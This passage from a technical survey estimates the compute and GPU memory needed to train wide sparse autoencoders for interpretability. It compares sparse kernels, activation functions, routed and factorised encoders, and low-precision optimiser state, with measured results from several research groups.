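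All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, but even the largest lacked latents for many concepts that the model can write about. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. To check whether a concept had a latent, they gave the model a prompt ending with that concept, took the five most active latents and used a model to describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description specifically matched the concept.

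They repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had its own latent depended strongly on how often its name appeared in the training data. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of getting its own.

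They also suggest that the training data should grow in proportion to the number of latents, if each latent's concept has to appear in it a fixed number of times. This makes it possible to estimate the resources needed to capture rarer concepts. The table assumes a hidden size of 7,168, 3,000 training tokens per latent and no dead latents. For comparison, the GPT-4 dictionary used 2,500 tokens per latent.

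| Frequency of the concept | Latents | Tokens | H100 hours | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 100,000 | 300 million | 1.4 | 23 GB |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 3 billion | 140 | 229 GB |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 30 billion | 14,000 | 2.3 TB |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 300 billion | 1.4 million | 23 TB |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 3 trillion | 140 million | 229 TB |

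Capturing a concept that is ten times rarer takes about 100 times the compute. A university group could afford the first two rows for one layer, and a large company could afford the third. Anyone who needs a particular rare concept could instead train on text where it is common. The frequency rule comes from general text, but the same reasoning suggests that a modest dictionary would then be enough.

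A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state could together specify New York City. This may be enough to reconstruct the activation, but it makes the concept harder for a researcher to find.

### Dead latents

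Under the dense formula, a dead latent costs as much to train as a live one. The share of dead latents in Anthropic's SAEs rose steeply with width:

| Width | Dead | Live latents | Cost per live latent, compared with no dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.02 times |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 times |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | 2.9 times |

The largest SAE was eight times as wide as the middle one but had only 4.3 times as many live latents. Some of the dead latents may have been useful earlier in training, so the last column is an upper estimate of the waste.

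OpenAI's team found that the problem could be much worse, and also that it was largely avoidable. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in their tests. Gao and colleagues made two changes that together prevented most of this:

- They started each latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, so that it initially responded to the pattern it would write.
- They added a second training target. The program takes latents that haven't activated for about 10 million tokens and trains them to predict whatever the rest of the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which gives them a way back into use.

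The second target adds about 10% to the compute. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead. The compute per live latent was therefore 1.10 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.2 times the ideal, compared with 2.9 times for Anthropic's largest SAE. Such a method is worth including from the start when training a wide dictionary, because few other changes save as much compute for so little work.

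The usual test for dead latents becomes unreliable in very wide dictionaries. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate in 10 million tokens. A latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would be counted as dead about 99% of the time, even if it worked perfectly. The second training target would then keep pushing it towards other patterns. A dictionary meant for very rare concepts needs a much longer test, and some of the latents now counted as dead may just activate rarely.

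### Whether extra latents find new concepts

The frequency rule depends on extra latents going to new concepts, but they can also split concepts that the dictionary already covers. Templeton and colleagues found both in Anthropic's SAEs. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. The two larger SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest.

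*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies how curved representations could limit what an SAE gains from more latents. Some concepts vary continuously, such as a position on a circle, and a model may represent them with a curved surface (a manifold) instead of a single direction. An SAE can reduce its loss a little by covering the surface with more latents, each responding to a smaller patch. If the concept appears often in the data, these extra latents can reduce the loss more than learning a rare concept would.

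Their model of the process uses two exponents. The i-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on one concept falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, it grows only as

M^((1+β) ÷ (1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, where only the most common concept was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million concepts, because almost all of the training compute went into describing that one concept in finer detail.

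The total error falls as a power of the width in both cases, so a smooth scaling law can't show which case a real dictionary falls into. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents activate in two of Google's SAEs. But those frequencies fall as about i^−0.57 and i^−0.74, which would make α negative by their definition, so the estimate is hard to use.

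Two other results are more encouraging. When the concept's strength varied as well as its position on the surface, which the researchers consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped adding latents after about two per dimension. If many latents covered one small surface, they would point in almost the same direction as one another, but few did in Google's SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Extra width therefore probably finds new concepts in most dictionaries, but the number of latents is an upper limit on the number of concepts.

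### A full set of latents compared with training the model

Templeton and colleagues thought that their dictionaries were probably short of the full set by orders of magnitude. They wrote in 2024 that finding every feature in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". Anthropic hasn't published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the cost formula allows a test on a model like Kimi K2, with 61 layers and 32 billion active parameters. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, an assumed round number, the training compute was:

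6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion = 2.9e24 FLOP

The table compares this with the dense cost of one SAE for every layer:

| SAE for each of 61 layers | Total FLOP | Compared with training the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents, 3 billion tokens | 1.6e22 | 0.5% |
| 16 million latents, 40 billion tokens | 3.4e24 | 1.2 times |
| 1 billion latents, 3 trillion tokens | 1.6e28 | 5,500 times |

If training tokens grow in proportion to the dictionary's width M, the two amounts of compute are equal at about 14 million latents per layer. If tokens grow only as M^0.65, they are equal at about 24 million. Anthropic's largest dictionary had 12 million live latents for one layer and still lacked many of the concepts the researchers looked for. So the 2024 statement holds for dense training if a full set means a separate latent for every rare concept at every layer.

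Better algorithms would not change the conclusion much. A sixfold cut in arithmetic, the most that Gao and colleagues expect from sparse kernels in theory, would raise the break-even width from 14 million to only about 33 million, because compute grows with the square of the width. A larger saving would have to come from not training every layer separately, or from learning rare concepts with less data. Training a dictionary of moderate size for every layer, as in the first row of the table, is more practical. It takes about 8,700 H100 hours in this example, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model.

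### Whether the relative cost rises with model size

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that dictionary learning costs more as models grow, but that it is unclear whether it grows faster or slower than the model. The formulas make the question more precise. A standard transformer has about 12 × hidden size² weights in each layer. Dividing the cost of an SAE at every layer by the cost of training the model then gives:

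relative cost ≈ (width ÷ (6 × hidden size)) × (SAE tokens ÷ model tokens)

The number of layers cancels out. The relative compute stays the same at every scale if the dictionary's width grows in proportion to the model's hidden size, and the SAE's training tokens in proportion to the model's. It falls as models grow if researchers keep using 1 million latents and 3 billion tokens. It rises if larger models need width to grow faster than hidden size and the ratio of SAE tokens to model tokens doesn't shrink enough to compensate.

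Some evidence suggests that larger models need wider dictionaries. Gao and colleagues compared models from the GPT-4 family, the smallest with about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. With 32 active latents, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error less. But OpenAI didn't publish the models' hidden sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether the required width grew faster than hidden size. Fixing the number of active latents at 32 may also bias the comparison against the larger models, which could have more concepts in use on each token.

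The comparison is even harder for mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2, which use only a small part of their parameters on each token. This keeps their training compute low, but they can store knowledge in all their parameters. If the number of concepts depends on total parameters, training a complete dictionary would take more compute, relative to training the model, than the formula for a standard transformer suggests. No direct measurement was available when Sharkey and colleagues wrote their review, because no public project had trained dictionaries on every set of activations in a model.

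## Doing less arithmetic per token: activation functions, sparse kernels and routed encoders

Most of the arithmetic in dense training is spent on latents that are zero. GPU code that skips them can cut the total arithmetic by up to a factor of six without changing the resulting dictionary. Saving more requires changing how the encoder finds the active latents, which usually makes the dictionary somewhat worse.

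### Which products sparsity can shrink

Each of the six matrix multiplications in a training step takes 2 × width × hidden size FLOP per token. The table shows them for a width of 1 million latents, Kimi's hidden size of 7,168, 50 active latents and batches of 4,096 tokens.

| Product | Result | Dense FLOP per token | Sparse FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | Strength of each latent | 14.3 billion | 14.3 billion |
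| Decoder, forward | Rebuilt activation | 14.3 billion | 0.7 million |
| Decoder gradient | Changes to the decoder's weights | 14.3 billion | 0.7 million |
| Latent gradient | Error carried back to the latents | 14.3 billion | 0.7 million |
| Encoder gradient | Changes to the encoder's weights | 14.3 billion | 0.7 million |
| Input-bias gradient | Changes to the bias subtracted from the input | 14.3 billion | 3.5 million |
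| Total | | 86 billion | 14.3 billion |

In the forward pass, the decoder only has to add up the directions of the active latents. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its decoder weights don't need to change for that token. If the activation function also gives inactive latents no gradient, their encoder weights don't need to change either.

Computing the input-bias gradient takes less arithmetic for a different reason. Training needs only the sum of this gradient over the batch, so the program can add up the latents' gradients first and multiply by the encoder once per batch instead of once per token. A dense program can do the same. An SAE without this bias has only five products, so the maximum saving is fivefold instead of sixfold.

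The encoder's forward pass stays dense because the program doesn't know which latents are active until it has computed all of them.

Gao and colleagues built this method in 2024 to train their 16-million-latent dictionary. They wrote two sparse kernels, one to multiply a dense matrix by a matrix of mostly zeros and one to compute only selected entries of a matrix product. The encoder's forward pass then took up much of the remaining compute. They report that a naive program can be ten times slower at the largest scale, but this figure includes their other engineering improvements, and they don't report separate timings for the kernels.

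With the full sixfold reduction in arithmetic, the dictionary with 1 million latents and 3 billion training tokens would need about 24 H100 hours instead of 140. The GPT-4 dictionary would need about 5,000 instead of 31,000, again assuming a hidden size of 7,168. Both estimates optimistically assume that the GPUs stay as efficient as in dense training.

### Why the time saved is smaller

A dense multiplication loads each weight from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, while a sparse one fetches a different set of rows for each token. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, but a sparse decoder does only one multiplication and one addition for each two-byte weight. Unless the rows are already in the chip's cache, the decoder runs at no more than about 1/300 of peak speed.

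Measurements from CLT-Forge show how much this matters. For each token, its sparse decoder looks up the rows of the active latents and sums them in a single operation, using a standard PyTorch function called embedding_bag. Draye and colleagues compared its speed with dense decoding at a hidden size of 2,048 and three expansion factors (width divided by hidden size):

| Expansion | Width | Active latents at break-even | Share of latents active |
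|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 16,384 | about 20 | 1 in 820 |
| 16 times | 32,768 | about 50 | 1 in 655 |
| 32 times | 65,536 | about 100 | 1 in 655 |

When the two decoders take the same time, the sparse one does less than a six-hundredth of the dense one's arithmetic. The sparse decoder's advantage grows with width, because the dense decoder slows down while the sparse one still fetches the same number of rows.

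The table below uses these break-even points to make a rough estimate for a whole SAE training step. It assumes that 50 latents are active and that the other sparse products have the same speed relative to dense products as CLT-Forge's decoder.

| Width | Estimated speed-up of a training step |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 1.2 times, all from the input-bias trick |
| 65,000 | 2 times |
| 262,000 | 4 times |
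| 1 million | 5.3 times |

Better kernels would increase the gains for narrow dictionaries. For a CLT on Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues measured a 1.6-fold gain over dense code that split the work across GPUs in the same way. A group training SAEs with 16,000 latents can do without sparse kernels, but at a million latents the kernels save most of the compute.

### Activation functions as a cost choice

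The activation function determines which latents stay active. It also affects how many latents die, how many trial runs a team needs and how easily the team can use sparse kernels.

Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, together with a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. The penalty controls L0 only indirectly, so a team has to train several SAEs to find the right setting. For their ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues searched over 20 combinations of five penalty strengths and four learning rates.

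TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. This fixes L0 in advance, so the team has no sparsity penalty to tune. TopK also suits sparse kernels, because every token has the same number of active latents and the others get no gradient from the reconstruction error. The extra loss term that revives dead latents does give some of them a gradient, but it adds little work because it typically uses only 512 latents per token and reuses the encoder's output.

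BatchTopK, described in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this ranking so that a token's latents don't depend on the other texts in the batch.

Estimating the threshold takes little compute, but a poor estimate can cancel the benefit. Zhuo and colleagues estimated one threshold per latent for a CLT from about 8 million tokens, 0.3% of the training budget. They averaged over only the batches in which a latent was active, which made the thresholds too high. The average number of active latents dropped from 360 to 289, and the unexplained variance rose from 27.0% to 29.0%. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) used a single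 threshold for all latents, chosen to give the intended L0. Its BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B lost no accuracy, so a shared threshold seems safer.

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training, but L0 again depends on a penalty. McDougall and colleagues use a quadratic penalty that pulls L0 towards a target. When Zhuo and colleagues tried this on their CLT with a target of 360, L0 stalled at 452 because the pull weakens near the target. The run also left 41% of the latents dead, compared with about 3% for TopK, which means about 1.6 times the compute per live latent at the same width. Sparse kernels don't avoid this extra compute, because the encoder still computes every dead latent for every token. Many latents die if L0 falls too fast, so the team needed repeated runs to tune the penalty.

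Zhuo and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and other evidence is more favorable to JumpReLU. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no difference in quality between JumpReLU and TopK for single-layer SAEs. At an L0 of 32, JumpReLU explained 81.3% of the variance and TopK 80.9%; at an L0 of 64, the figures were 84.4% and 85.2%. JumpReLU's main disadvantage is therefore the tuning, since the researchers had to train JumpReLU SAEs at several penalty strengths and interpolate to compare the two at equal L0.

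JumpReLU's effect on sparse kernels depends on the training recipe. Its threshold is a step with no useful slope for training, so the program treats it as a short ramp. A latent just below its threshold can then influence how the threshold changes. Updating the threshold this way adds only a few operations per latent, on values the encoder has already computed. If the recipe also passes gradients from inactive latents to their encoder weights, the encoder gradient becomes denser and sparse kernels save less compute.

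JumpReLU also starts training with many active latents, and their number varies from token to token. CLT-Forge handles this by monitoring L0 and switching from dense to sparse decoding once L0 drops below the break-even point. In the run on Llama 3.2 1B with an expansion of 32, L0 fell below 100 a third of the way through training, so sparse decoding was faster for about two-thirds of the run. McDougall and colleagues also combined JumpReLU with a variant of OpenAI's kernels.

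### One run for several sparsity levels

Researchers often want the same dictionary at several L0 values, as in *Gemma Scope 2*. Lowering k after training is a poor substitute for separate runs. When Balagansky and colleagues lowered it in SAEs trained with 128 active latents, reconstruction got worse and many more latents almost never activated.

An alternative, HierarchicalTopK, ranks the active latents by strength. It computes the reconstruction error using only the strongest latent, then the strongest two, and so on up to k, and trains on the average of these errors. On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE with 65,536 latents matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, so it needed one training run instead of three. Computing the error at only every eighth latent worked equally well.

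Computing the extra errors seems to add little time. A HierarchicalTopK training step took 10.05 milliseconds, against 10.48 for OpenAI's kernel and 9.92 for a version of that kernel with the same optimisations. But the benchmark used batches of only 64 tokens, for which even dense arithmetic would take only about 0.2 milliseconds on an H100 at 50% efficiency, so the timings mostly reflect memory traffic and other overheads. A team should repeat the test with batches of several thousand tokens before relying on it.

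### Routing each token to a smaller encoder

With sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass accounts for most of the work in a wide dictionary. A Switch SAE reduces it by dividing the dictionary into N smaller SAEs, called experts, and using only one for each token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted the idea from mixture-of-experts language models. It works as follows:

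1. A small router gives each expert a probability, based on the activation.
2. The program sends the activation to the most probable expert, which works like an ordinary TopK SAE.
3. The program multiplies the expert's output by its probability, so that training can improve the router as well as the expert.
4. An extra loss term encourages the router to use all experts equally.

At the same total width, the encoder computes only 1/N as many latents per token, and its raw output takes 1/N of the memory.

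On GPT-2 small, with 32 active latents, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of ordinary TopK SAEs using about a tenth of the training FLOPs. Mudide and colleagues calculated this saving from a formula for dense training and didn't measure running time.

The savings from routing and sparse kernels may not multiply. According to CLT-Forge's break-even points, a sparse decoder with 50 active latents is faster than a dense one only above roughly 33,000 latents. If a dictionary of 1 million latents is split among 64 experts, each holds about 16,000, so dense code would be faster inside the experts. A team that already gets a 5.3-fold speed-up from sparse kernels would then get only about another twofold speed-up from routing that cuts dense FLOP tenfold. With fewer, wider experts, the team could benefit more from both methods.

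A Switch SAE also needs more latents to reach the same error, which means more memory for weights. At equal width, with eight experts and 64 active latents, it reconstructs less:

| Activations | Unexplained variance, TopK | Unexplained variance, Switch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, residual stream | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8, MLP output | 21.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 3.9% | 4.5% |

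Unexplained variance rises by a relative 15% to 22% in all three cases, including the residual stream, where Mudide and colleagues describe the effect as minimal. The absolute loss is largest for the MLP output. Transcoders also have to predict MLP outputs, so routing may be a poor fit for them, although the researchers didn't test this.

Part of the loss comes from duplicated latents. If tokens containing the same concept go to different experts, each expert has to learn it separately. Mudide and colleagues counted a latent as a duplicate if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. About 5% to 10% of the latents in Switch SAEs were duplicates, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. Duplicates also make graphs harder to interpret, because a researcher has to recognise that two latents stand for the same concept.

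### Using several experts per token

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tried to remove the duplicates by using at least two experts per token. Their Scale SAE picks the strongest latents across all the chosen experts, so the experts can supply different parts of the same activation. It also amplifies the differences between each latent's encoder weights and the average for its expert. They report 99% fewer redundant latents and 24% lower reconstruction error than earlier routed SAEs. Most of the improvement came from adding a second expert; more than two helped little.

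Xu and colleagues gave every design the same number of FLOP per token, which left the ordinary TopK SAE with only 768 latents, compared with 24,576 in total for the Scale SAE. GPT-2 small's activations also have 768 dimensions, so the TopK SAE was far narrower than a normal dictionary. The Scale SAE's error was 37% to 43% lower than the best baseline's at L0 values of 32 to 128, but these results don't show how much compute it saves at equal quality.

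In the same tests, the Switch SAE did not outperform the 768-latent TopK SAE, which seems to contradict the results of Mudide and colleagues. Expert size may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues gave each Switch expert 768 latents, while Mudide and colleagues used 24,576 per expert in their equal-FLOP comparison. The compute saved by using very small experts may therefore not be worth the loss in quality. Neither team tested routing at the widths where a large project would need it most.

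### Building latents from pairs

KronSAE, the design that Kurochkin and colleagues propose, makes the encoder smaller without a router. It divides the dictionary into groups called heads. Each head computes two short lists of intermediate values, or pre-latents, and every pair with one value from each list forms a latent. If the two values are u and v, the latent's strength is

√(u × v) if both are positive, and 0 otherwise.

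A head with lists of length m and n therefore produces m × n latents from m + n rows of encoder weights. With m = n = 4, it produces 16 latents from eight rows, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents needs 8,192 encoder rows. The decoder keeps its full size. If m = 1, the head needs n + 1 rows for n latents, so there is no saving.

Kurochkin and colleagues tested KronSAE on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 65,536 latents. KronSAE cut the encoder's FLOP by more than 40% and reduced explained variance by less than 1%. In a very wide dictionary with sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass takes nearly all the training time, so this would make training up to 1.7 times as fast. At 65,536 latents, that pass takes only about a third of the time by the estimate above, so training would be about 15% faster.

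One drawback of this design is that the pre-latents often mix several meanings. One of them responded to the suffix "-like", to geographical directions and to spiritual concepts. The final latents are more specific, because the second value in each pair selects one of these meanings, and they scored higher than TopK latents in automated interpretability tests. But latents in the same head can't vary independently. If two values in each list are positive, all four combinations are positive, even if the text contains only two of the corresponding concepts. The unwanted combinations can then take places among the k strongest.

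KronSAE works better with TopK than with JumpReLU. At an L0 of 32, it explained 81.4% of the variance with TopK, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary TopK SAE. With JumpReLU it explained 79.0%, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary version. KronSAE can also be combined with routing, and a Switch SAE with KronSAE encoders matched the ordinary Switch SAE in most configurations.

### Choosing between the techniques

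TopK and sparse kernels are a sensible starting point for a wide dictionary, because both work at GPT-4 scale and the kernels don't affect quality. Routing and factorised encoders could save more computation, but the evidence comes from much smaller models, so a team should first compare them with an optimised TopK SAE on a small dictionary.

| Technique | Part of the bill it cuts | Measured factor | Largest model tested |
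|---|---|---|---|
| TopK instead of JumpReLU | Tuning runs and dead latents | 3% dead instead of 41%, in one CLT comparison | Qwen3-8B for the comparison, GPT-4 for TopK alone |
| HierarchicalTopK | Separate runs for each L0 | 1 run instead of 3 | Gemma 2 2B |
| OpenAI's sparse kernels | All products except the encoder's forward pass | Up to 6 in theory, no separate timing | GPT-4 |
| CLT-Forge's sparse decoder | Decoding | Faster below about 20, 50 or 100 active latents at 8, 16 or 32 times expansion | Llama 3.2 1B |
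| Switch SAE | All products, by using one expert per token | About 10 in FLOP at equal error, not timed | GPT-2 small (Gemma 2 2B at equal width only) |
| Scale SAE | Duplicated latents in routed SAEs | 24% lower error than earlier routed SAEs, no saving measured at equal quality | GPT-2 small |
| KronSAE | Encoder | About 1.7 in encoder FLOP, for less than 1% of explained variance | Gemma 2 2B |

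## Fitting a wide dictionary into GPU memory: low precision, recomputation and sharding

A wide dictionary often becomes too large for GPU memory before the compute to train it becomes too expensive. A team can store numbers in fewer bits, recompute intermediate results instead of keeping them, or split the dictionary across GPUs. The first two are enough to fit an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B on a single H100.

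### What fills the memory

Gemma 2 2B has a hidden size of 2,304, so an SAE with 1,048,576 latents has:

2 × 1,048,576 × 2,304 = 4.83 billion parameters

The table gives estimates of the GPU memory this SAE needs during training with batches of 4,096 tokens. One GiB is about 1.07 GB, and an H100 has about 79 GiB available.

| | Everything in 32 bits | 16-bit weights and gradients, 8-bit optimiser state |
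|---|---|---|
| Weights | 18 GiB | 9 GiB |
| Gradients | 18 GiB | 9 GiB |
| Optimiser state (Adam's two running statistics) | 36 GiB | 9 GiB |
| One copy of the encoder's output | 16 GiB | 8 GiB |

The encoder's output is the widest tensor, and training holds several tensors of its shape at once, including the values before and after the activation function and their gradients. Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026) gives peak memory for a dictionary a quarter as wide, and its figures imply about eight such tensors. At 1,048,576 latents, an ordinary training step would therefore need about 200 GiB in 32 bits or about 90 GiB in the smaller formats, both more than one H100 can hold.

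A small programming mistake can cancel the memory savings from low precision. In Goodfire's first attempt, every low-precision recipe ran out of memory at the same width as full precision. The program kept a few small items, such as biases, in 32 bits for safety. When it combined one of them with the encoder's 16-bit output, the whole result became 32-bit. Fixing this cut peak memory at 262,144 latents from 42.7 to 22.5 GiB.

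### Which numbers can lose precision

Goodfire compared eleven training recipes on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The recipes differed in the precision of the weights, matrix products and optimiser state. Some used bf16, a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit float but fewer digits. Others used fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format, or the integer formats int8 and int4. The main comparison trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and an average of 100 active per token, using 500 million training tokens.

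One test was a standard probing benchmark with 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, in which a simple classifier uses only one, two or five latents. The other measured how well the SAE reconstructs unusually large activations that were not in its training data. These came mainly from the first position of each sequence, where Gemma's activation vectors are about 14 times as long as usual.

The table shows the error on Gemma's first-position activations, relative to the full-precision SAE's error. The last two columns come from a separate test with 1,048,576 latents, in which every recipe also used recomputation.

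| Recipe | Relative error | Training runs | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 1.00 | 3 | does not fit | – |
| fp8 products, one scale per matrix | 0.98 | 1 | not reported | – |
| bf16 weights, 32-bit state | 0.99 | 1 | not reported | – |
| fp8 products, one scale per row | 1.03 | 1 | not reported | – |
| The same, with a more precise gradient | 1.05 | 1 | not reported | – |
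| bf16 weights, bf16 state | 1.22 | 1 | 54.4 GiB | 0.80 |
| bf16 weights, int8 state, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 3 | 45.5 GiB | 0.81 |
| bf16 weights, int8 state | 23.5 | 3 | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 |
| bf16 weights, int4 state | 24.4 | 3 | 77.3 GiB | 0.99 |
| fp8 products, int8 state | 30.9 | 3 | 45.5 GiB | 0.84 |
| bf16 weights, fp8 state | 65.7 | 3 | 45.5 GiB | 0.76 |

Low-precision weights and matrix products barely reduce quality. Quality is more sensitive to the precision of the optimiser state, and starts to drop somewhere between 16 and 8 bits. Smaller formats also save time. At 262,144 latents, bf16 weights with int8 optimiser state needed 45% of the memory of full precision and ran 1.4 times as fast.

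The int4 recipe needs the most memory of the low-precision recipes, even though its stored state is the smallest. At each update, the software library expands both of Adam's statistics to 32 bits, which takes another 36 GiB. A better library could avoid this, but int4 also lowered the probing scores on both models, so Goodfire advises against it.

The 23-fold error matters more for some uses of the dictionary than for others. On the tokens it trained on, the int8 SAE explained 80.6% of the variance, compared with 81.5% for the full-precision SAE, so a researcher who ignores the first position may never notice the difference. But every sequence has a first position, and the int8 SAE also has a larger error on other large activations. On Gemma's special tokens later in the text, its error was 27 times that of the full-precision SAE.

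Large activations seem to trigger the failure, because all eleven recipes reconstructed unfamiliar tokens with small activations about equally well. But activation size doesn't determine how bad the failure is. Qwen's first-position activations have 55 times the usual norm, yet int8 state raised their error by a factor of only 5.6.

Results on these tokens can be poor even in full precision, where the error on large activations was 2.8 times the error on ordinary tokens at 32,768 latents and 17 times at 131,072. A team that trains a wide dictionary should therefore run this test whatever format it uses.

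### Why the probes missed the failure

Goodfire cut its text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so only about one token in a thousand is at the start of a sequence. The probing benchmark averages over hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens, so failures on these few barely change the result.

The benchmark is also noisy. Its score, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Int8 state lowered it by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, while full-precision runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.0056 and 0.0040. Most of the noise comes from fitting the classifiers. In one case, two SAEs trained with identical settings differed by 0.0084 in AUROC but by about 0.0001 in explained variance. So int8 state may still have an effect too small for the benchmark to detect. RAVEL, a test of whether editing latents changes the model's behaviour as intended, showed no clear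 loss either.

Goodfire repeated the comparison with Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Their scores varied much less between seeds, and this time the benchmark detected a loss of 0.0061 from int8 state. But the error on large activations was 43 times that of full precision, so the probes give little idea of the problem's size even when they detect it.

### How stochastic rounding helps

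Adam's statistics are running averages that change slowly. One of them tracks the squared gradient, and with typical settings each step keeps 99.9% of the old value and adds 0.1% of the new one. Suppose the stored value is 100, the format can hold only whole numbers, and the new gradients are close to zero. The next value should be 99.9, but ordinary rounding returns it to 100. This repeats at every step, so the average never falls. Because Adam divides each update by the square root of this average, a value stuck too high makes the updates too small.

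Stochastic rounding chooses between the two nearest values at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct. For example, it rounds 99.9 up to 100 in 90% of cases and down to 99 in the other 10%. Over many steps, the stored value follows the true one. In Goodfire's test, this reduced the relative error from 23.5 to 2.1. It took no extra memory and made each step about 1.6% slower, so there is little reason to use int8 state without it.

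Stochastic rounding can fail at 4 bits. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* that a rounding rule can be correct on average for the squared gradient but still wrong for the update. If a small value rounds to zero, Adam divides by a number close to zero and the next update can be very large. When they trained an 834-million-parameter language model in a 4-bit format that included zero, ordinary stochastic rounding was unstable. Training stayed close to the 32-bit run when they chose the rounding probabilities to keep the final scaling factor correct on average. They tested only language models, so it is unclear how well this would work for dictionaries.

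Another approach, used in *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), is to take the square root of the squared-gradient average before rounding it, which spreads the values more evenly over the 8-bit range. Training diverged when evenly spaced 8-bit values were used without such a step. The full method also stores the weights and gradients in fewer bytes. It needs 7 bytes per parameter instead of 16, which would reduce the memory for the Gemma dictionary from 72 GiB to 31 GiB. It caused no measurable loss of quality on standard vision and language benchmarks, but Goodfire's results suggest also checking large activations before using it for an SAE.

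Int8 optimiser state causes an additional problem for JumpReLU SAEs, because the optimiser also has to adjust each latent's threshold. With the same sparsity penalty, Goodfire's full-precision SAE ended with an L0 of 17, the int8 version with 70, and the int8 version with stochastic rounding with 86. The problem was not visible in the training loss. Int8 state made the threshold updates about 13 times smaller, too small to raise the thresholds properly. Keeping the optimiser state for the thresholds in 32 bits largely fixed this in a shorter run, although Goodfire tried only one seed. The 32-bit state takes very little memory, about 8 MB for a million thresholds.

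### Recomputing the encoder's output in blocks

With smaller formats, an ordinary training step still takes about 90 GiB, largely because the program keeps copies of the encoder's output from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. With recomputation, it works on one block of 65,536 latents at a time, discards the intermediate results after each block, and computes them again during the backward pass. For a batch of 4,096 tokens in bf16, one block's output takes 0.5 GiB, compared with 8 GiB for all 1,048,576 latents.

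The activation function still selects the strongest latents from the whole dictionary, so the training objective doesn't change. Goodfire measured the cost with bf16 weights and int8 state:

| Latents | Ordinary step | With recomputation | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | 44.6 GiB | 22.9 GiB | 51% | 1.39 times |
| 786,432 | 66.8 GiB | 34.2 GiB | 51% | 1.31 times |

Processing fewer tokens at a time also shrinks the encoder's output. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the documentation for a library from the research group EleutherAI, describes an option that splits each batch before it reaches the encoder. This works well for TopK, which treats every token separately. It would change the result with BatchTopK, which would select the strongest activations within each smaller batch instead of across the full batch.

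### A million latents on one H100

Goodfire combined recomputation with 8-bit optimiser state to train an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100. Gemma 2 2B ran on the same GPU and supplied the activations. Peak memory was 56.5 GiB, and each step took 0.78 seconds.

The run lasted only 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens, which is less than one token per latent. Goodfire didn't measure the quality of this SAE, and its quality tests stopped at 524,288 latents. The run shows that training at this width fits on the GPU, but not that it produces a good dictionary.

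At the same speed, training on 3 billion tokens would take:

3 billion ÷ 4,096 × 0.78 seconds ≈ 159 hours

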